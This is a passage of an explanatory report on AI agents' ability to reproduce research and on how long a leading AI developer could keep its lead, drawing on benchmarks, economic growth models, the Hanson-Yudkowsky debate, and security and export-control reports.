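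Part of the rise from 21 to 93 may come from the test version and the software used with the model, rather than from better models. PaperBench also has a version that grades the code without running it, and o1 scored 43.4 on that version but 24.4 on the full one. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes AiScientist, a system that scored 33.7 on the full version with the GLM-5 model, about 11 points more than GLM-5 scored in a simpler set-up.

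*CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have trouble because a paper is not a specification that anyone can execute. A paper may give the equations in full but leave out how to prepare the data, so the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess affects everything it builds afterward. The *CLEAR* system first turns the paper into an explicit list of what to build, which a person can check, and then gives the parts to cheap models. It scored 29.9 at an average cost of $7.91 per paper.

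The Decoder reports that in one of Alibaba's demonstrations, Qwen3.8-Max received a paper on choosing training data, with no starter code. Over about five days, it wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. People often fail to reproduce AI papers, so this is a substantial result, though Alibaba chose the example.

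An agent on PaperBench also has an advantage over a real copier, since the papers' authors supplied clarifications wherever the text was unclear.

### Is it the idea or the procedure that helps?

Two other benchmarks varied how much help the agents received, which comes close to measuring how useful a core idea is without the routine work.

The older one uses a contest among programmers to train a small language model, GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the program behind one record and asked them to match the next. The score is the share of the improvement that the agent recovers:

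share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent managed nine, it recovered half.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. Given an outline of the new program in simplified code, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 per cent. Given a description in the style of a short paper, it recovered only 12 to 25 per cent, depending on the set-up. The best result with all the hints together was 46 per cent.

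Agents did worse when they had to build on their own work. Starting from the original program, o3-mini recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement. When it then had to start from its own imperfect version, it recovered about 20 per cent of the second improvement and none of the third. Someone copying a large system is in the same position, because each part has to work with the parts they have already copied. These models are old, and today's would very likely do much better.

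*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models and across the sciences. It built 60 research projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics, and gave each to the agents in four forms with the same data, goal and scoring. In one project, an agent has to predict how a physical system will change. The fullest form supplies the equation, the numerical method and the steps for solving it. The next gives only the type of equation and suitable methods. The third leaves the agent to work out both from the data, and the last also adds irrelevant information.

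| What the agent receives | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| Method, without the procedure | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

The average system scored 22 points lower without the procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower when the method was removed as well. The best system did no worse without the method. Agents given only the method used 59 per cent more tokens than those given the full procedure, compared with 25 per cent more when they chose a method themselves. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method can tie agents to one approach while leaving them to reconstruct the missing steps.

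For these agents, nearly all the value was in the routine detail. But a model trained on the scientific literature may already be able to pick a suitable standard method. A hint about an unpublished method would probably help much more, as it helped the groups that followed the first CRISPR result.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

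### Desk work without a test suite

Agents do much worse at some other jobs done entirely on a computer. *GeneBench Pro*, released in June 2026, is a set of 129 problems in analysing genetic data. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5 per cent of them, up from 12.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. Models often completed much of an analysis and noticed problems in the data, but did not act on them.

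Tax work gave a similar result. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 professional assignments involving 1,789 files. The agents have to investigate a client's records and find issues the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95 per cent of the marking criteria in only 10.8 per cent of its attempts.

The strict pass mark makes the models look worse than grading by the percentage of criteria met would. If an assignment has 20 independent criteria and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet 18 on average but has only a 39 per cent chance of meeting at least 19. A client may still need the strict standard, because one missed form can lead to a penalty.

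Bun's agents made plenty of mistakes too, but the tests exposed most of them. No program can detect when a tax agent has overlooked a trust in another country. A firm could write automated checks for common mistakes, which is the kind of work Bun's developers had done over several years. Someone experienced still has to review the rest, so the saving depends on how much faster reviewing the work is than doing it.

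### A trial at the laboratory bench

Hands-on work is harder to test because researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then attempted the same core set of biology tasks in a laboratory.

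Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole set, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

Only about one person in 17 finished, so the trial was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent, the expected difference would have been only four or five people. But the result does count against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few months.

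Trials are slow compared with AI development. This one took place in the summer of 2025, and several generations of models had appeared before the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal in that time, and later ones may be better at diagnosing a mistake from a photograph or a vague description, so the same trial might come out differently today. A beginner would still have to practise, and some steps take days however good the advice is.

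### Can AI pick up know-how that nobody wrote down?

AI has apparently done routine work itself in one office job, customer support. For *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies while workers chatted with customers. Its developer had trained it on earlier conversations, with extra attention to how the most successful workers handled theirs. Workers received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

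The assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14 per cent on average. The gain was 34 per cent for the newest and least skilled workers, while the most experienced gained very little. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like their best colleagues. When the assistant broke down, people who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions.

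The best workers had never had to explain what they did, so their knowledge was mostly what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray argued that such knowledge goes unwritten because writing it down is costly. In this case, a computer extracted it cheaply from records the company already had.

Those records were unusually good. The text contained everything that passed between worker and customer, the company knew which conversations had ended well, and it had a great many conversations. The sapphire experiment had none of these advantages. Only a handful of people in the world could do it, and no instrument recorded how much grease the thread picked up from behind Chekhov's ear. Cameras and sensors could capture more of what a skilled technician does, but there would still be few examples of a rare skill to learn from.

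The records also belong to whoever did the work. An AI company could train a model on its own logs of failed training runs, and new staff could then ask the model why a run had gone wrong. Outsiders would have only the published paper and perhaps the weights. AI may therefore spread know-how faster within a company than to its competitors, unless employees leave or files leak.

### The slowest task

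Even if AI does part of a project almost instantly, the rest still takes time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat both production and research as made up of many tasks. When these tasks are poor substitutes for one another, progress depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

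A simple version treats the tasks as steps that follow one another. If AI can do a share a of the original work, measured by the time it took, and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

| Share of the time AI can take over | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

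Moving Bun to Rust was close to the bottom row, because agents could do nearly every step and a person mainly supervised. Most projects are in higher rows. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a model can at most halve the total time.

These shares can change. An AI system that chooses experiments well can reduce how many are needed, and a good simulation can replace some of them. AI might have found BASF's catalyst in far fewer than 6,500 tests. It might have helped less with the steel, since BASF learned what hydrogen does to steel only because the converters burst. AI can also add slow tasks, such as checking its output.

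Routine jobs now take little human effort when an agent can test each change within minutes. Agents can move a program to another language, connect two pieces of software, or rebuild a published method if its description is detailed enough. They can also do much of the programming for an AI laboratory's experiments, but the chips still need time to run the training. Faster programming would not have shortened Olmo 3's 47 days of training on text unless it had made the training more efficient.

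Other routine work has to wait for events outside the computer. Doctors cannot know whether a treatment helps patients live longer until enough time has passed, and Waymo could not show that its cars were safe without driving them for millions of miles. An insurer may need months to collect enough disputed claims to test a model. A regulator's review takes as long as its staff and the law require, and the queue could grow if companies file applications faster. A copier faces shorter delays only if someone else's trial results are public or the regulator will accept them.

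## How long can a leader in advanced AI expect to stay ahead?

So far, leaders in AI have stayed ahead by months. That lead could grow as AI does more of the research, because the leading company will have the best system for this research before its competitors do. People have argued since at least 2008 about whether this could put one project far ahead of the rest.

### Ten insights or thousands?

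The best-known argument began with a series of blog posts in late 2008, later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. It would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set further, and keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries.

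The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among many makers and users.

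Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a project's output feeds back into the project. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, whereas an AI that improved its own design would then be better at improving it further. He guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the machines of the time from superhuman ones, and that the last stage of improvement could take weeks or even hours.

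Later events have tested several of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's claims. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Since 2012, progress has depended on enormous increases in computation, which fits Hanson's view much better. But Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and today's leading models learned from text instead.

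Yudkowsky also expected rival projects to build systems so different that an improvement to one would be of little use to the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. Designs have since converged on the transformer, and an improvement to it now helps almost any developer who learns of it.

Readers still disagree about how many insights advanced AI requires. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 352-fold gain, which favours Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's view is supported by the years many companies spent cleaning data and debugging to turn that idea into today's models. The main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson remains untested, because no company has yet used self-improving AI to get years ahead of the others.

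### The Wright Flyer or an industry?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, returned to the question with Cotra and Yudkowsky in a written conversation in 2021. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars or solar panels. Such technologies start out poor, and many companies are making them by the time they matter to the economy. He thought the most extreme plausible case was that AI would develop like nuclear weapons.

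Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily point to the Wright Flyer, the first aeroplane, as to the atomic bomb. Christiano answered that people had to greatly improve the Wright Flyer before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as they did so.

They also argued about the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and some exaggeration in the scores, Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind had got about ten years ahead of the trend. He conceded that this was a big jump, but attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. He thought such jumps should be rare in a field where companies spend tens of billions of dollars.

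Yudkowsky argued that a technology could be close to a breakthrough and still have little economic effect. In his examples, someone with 95 per cent of what it takes to build a self-replicating organism does not get even 10 per cent of the effect, and a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations is almost worthless. Waymo's history supports him, since its rides multiplied only after its cars could operate without a human driver. But Waymo still had to build cars and win approval city by city, so a developer whose technology suddenly improves does not necessarily dominate the market right away.

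Since 2021, AI has become the sort of industry Christiano described, with several companies a few months apart. There have also been jumps, such as when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, although two mathematicians had obtained a closely related result weeks earlier.

### Why six months can be a small lead or a huge one

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* asks when one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough to dominate the world completely. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his answer that this depends on the gap in capability between the leader and the next project, which is larger when the takeoff (the climb from roughly human to far superhuman ability) is faster. Leads in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years, so whether a normal lead would be enough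 depends largely on the speed of the takeoff.

Suppose capability means the amount of research that a company's AI can do in a day, and that it doubles every D months for everyone. A leader that is L months ahead then has an advantage of:

capability ratio = 2^(L/D)

| Time to double | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a 200-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 7.6 years |
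| 3 months | 4 times | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 64 times | 7.6 months |

If capability doubles every year, a leader who is six months ahead has AI that does about 40 per cent more research than the follower's, and the follower could make up the difference by buying more chips. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI does 64 times as much research.

The 200-fold figure comes from an objection that Christiano added to KatjaGrace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it usually earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which would make its work worth about $10 trillion. A company spending $50 billion would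 need a 200-fold jump to reach the same value.

An accelerating takeoff would be even harder to follow. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After just under a year the leader has doubled its capability ten times, while a follower that started six months later has only just doubled once. The leader is then about 500 times as capable. (Doublings cannot go on getting shorter forever, because experiments take time and computers have limits.)

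These examples assume that the lag stays at six months while everything else speeds up. If the follower's AI also helps it catch up faster, the lag could shrink in proportion to the doubling time, and the gap would stay the same. That is plausible if the follower spends the lag writing code and running small experiments, but less plausible if it is waiting for a data centre or for chips that it cannot legally buy.

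A large gap in capability would not guarantee dominance. Christiano thought that a firm with a large economic lead would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's, unless its jump in capability took the world by surprise.

### A model of when a lead becomes permanent

Economists have tools for working out whether the gap between a leader and a follower will close. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two blocs of countries, one leading and one following. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It also assumes that AI works reliably, so it leaves out accidents and loss of control.

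Each gap tends to fade as the follower learns and invests, but the gaps also feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, then with plenty of hardware and after the initial head start is over:

rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that a gap fades by itself. The other two numbers measure how much use improves quality (β) and how much quality increases use (ρ). If both gaps fade by themselves, they still grow overall when:

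βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year on its own. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its ideas leak quickly.

A hardware shortage slows the leader at first by limiting how widely it can use its AI. But the leader also earns more and can spend some of the extra income on chips and data centres. If it reinvests enough, the shortage eventually protects its lead, because the follower cannot afford to match its spending.

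Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the set-up. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap grew much more slowly, and the leader's income averaged about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

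These shares depend heavily on the assumption that λₓ is equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50. When λₓ is positive, better AI makes AI improve faster, so the gap in quality reinforces itself and never closes. That happens in 62.5 per cent of draws, or roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 per cent of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Among the runs without self-improving AI, more than half converged.

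The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research could make software progress four times as fast, then assumed that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The model also keeps these numbers constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that the gap could settle at a large but finite size if catching up became easier as it widened.

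In the model, increasing the head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap. That share rose from 46 to 62 per cent if capital moved quickly into the more productive bloc, and from 39 to 58 per cent if it moved slowly.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12 per cent of cases with it.

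### Most technologies have no single winner

History gives little reason to expect a permanent winner in AI. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but every developed country now has all three technologies, and *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the balance of power hardly changed. The essay compares AI to the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI, much as America's rivals had slightly worse planes. A country without nuclear weapons, by contrast, has nothing almost as good.

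The essay makes exceptions for military technologies that arrive during a war and for a takeoff so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight. It argues that anyone who considers AI an ordinary technology should not also claim that coming second would be a disaster.

A temporary lead can still matter while it lasts. In the Second World War the German army relied heavily on horses while the American army had trucks, even though Germany had helped to invent the car. But this was largely because Germany had less industry and less oil, so the example illustrates the advantage of producing a technology in quantity more than the advantage of inventing it. Production capacity may also matter more than invention in AI if chips and power stations are harder to get than methods.

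### What can a leader keep to itself?

A leader can try to lengthen its lead by withholding things from its rivals. The table gives rough estimates of how much time the leader could gain by withholding each one.

| What the leader withholds | How rivals get it or do without | Likely gain in time |
|---|---|---|
| Core idea | Papers, rumours, independent discovery | Weeks to months if rivals are already close |
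| Detailed methods | Hiring, conversation, theft, their own experiments | Months; perhaps one to four years with strict secrecy |
| Weights | Theft, or training an equivalent model | Usually under a year so far; nothing after a theft |
| Staff | Better job offers | Probably months, since their knowledge dates quickly |
| Chips | Smuggling, renting abroad, local production, better methods | Perhaps six months to a year |

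The core idea is the hardest to protect for long. Four groups edited human cells within seven months of the first CRISPR paper, though some were already working on this when it was published. Even if a company hides its method, releasing the product shows others that the idea works.

Detailed methods are worth more to a rival and are almost as hard to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways they could get out. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. The experts consulted for the report thought that human weaknesses, such as careless talk or a recruited insider, gave even the less capable adversaries a good chance of obtaining them.

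To estimate what methods are worth in time, we can convert an advantage in computation into years:

years = log(advantage) / log(yearly growth)

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. If a company's secret methods cut the computation it needs tenfold, a rival without them would need about two years to catch up at that rate, or about four years if the cut were a hundredfold. These delays would halve if the rival also added enough chips to triple its computation each year, because its effective computation, which accounts for both chips and better methods, would then grow ninefold a year.

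The figures of ten and a hundred come from *Lock Down the Labs* in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They are his forecasts of how far ahead American methods could get if companies protected them. Leads in 2026 are well short of four years, but this does not prove him wrong, because he also expected the secrets to leak within one or two years. Rivals may instead have worked out the methods themselves. Mertens and colleagues' finding that computation explains most of frontier models' performance suggests that the secrets may also have been worth less than he thought.

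Weights are easier to guard, but losing them is worse because the thief gets a working model at once. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it. He worried most about the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because the thief could use it to speed up its own research, which might erase the lead. The thief would still need chips to run the model. The Navier–Stokes search used thousands of agents, and a country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many.

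A company can't force its staff to stay, and it can lose them to anyone who pays more. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese company offering $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets. But if methods improve threefold a year, that person's knowledge will be well out of date after two years. Their new colleagues also have to be able to use it.

### Chips and smuggling

Chips are the only item on the list that nobody can copy from a file or carry in their head. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has sometimes loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful older chip, to approved Chinese customers.

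In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that the controls made computation perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. By the formula above, that would delay them by about a year if only methods improve, and by about six months if the supply of chips also triples each year. A company can also make up for the higher price by spending more, if it can get enough chips.

Some chips reach China despite the export controls. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026), he said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Because smuggling is secret, it is hard to tell how much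 of China's computation depends on it.

China can also make its own chips. Situational Awareness estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B had only two to three times worse performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip, though it was unclear how many Huawei could make. It also predicted that electricity would become a tighter limit than chips for the largest training runs, and reported that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The export controls may therefore delay China less as Chinese factories improve. They also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from those factories, which could speed up the improvement.

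### Secrecy or openness?

Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their methods at once and prepare to guard their model weights against foreign states. He thought that only dozens of people needed to know the details of each breakthrough, so a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. Full protection against a determined state would take much more, including isolated data centres, security clearances and government help. The blog post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are a long way from such security and warns that these measures would slow research a lot, including safety research.

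Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow companies down, but argued that advancing at 90 per cent of full speed was better than having everything stolen. Whether it is better depends on the size of the lead. If a rival keeps up the leader's old pace, a 10 per cent slowdown shrinks the lead by about 1.2 months a year, so a one-year lead would last ten years and a five-month lead about four. Strict security is worth the slowdown if theft is likely and would wipe out the lead, but not if rivals are mostly catching up through their own research.

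Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that the burden of security rises steeply at higher levels, though they do not say how much security a company should choose. The first two of their five levels are ordinary good practice, which many leading companies may already follow. The top two could require shielded rooms and limits on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. Dividing knowledge among separate teams is central to their approach, but it leaves each person knowing only part of the project, as the British bomb designers found after Los Alamos.

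The case for openness depends partly on what people fear. Hanson pointed out that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. That gives people who worry about a single winner a reason to want methods to spread, though the risk of dangerous users is a reason to restrict them. Openness also brings in outside help, as OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication did. Secrecy may make rivals assume the worst about what a leader has and work harder to catch up.

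However, a company that has published a method or a set of weights cannot take it back if the technology turns out to be more dangerous than expected, while one that has kept it secret can still publish later.

Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly for safety. In Situational Awareness he argued that a leader might need to pause for about six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems. Such a pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.
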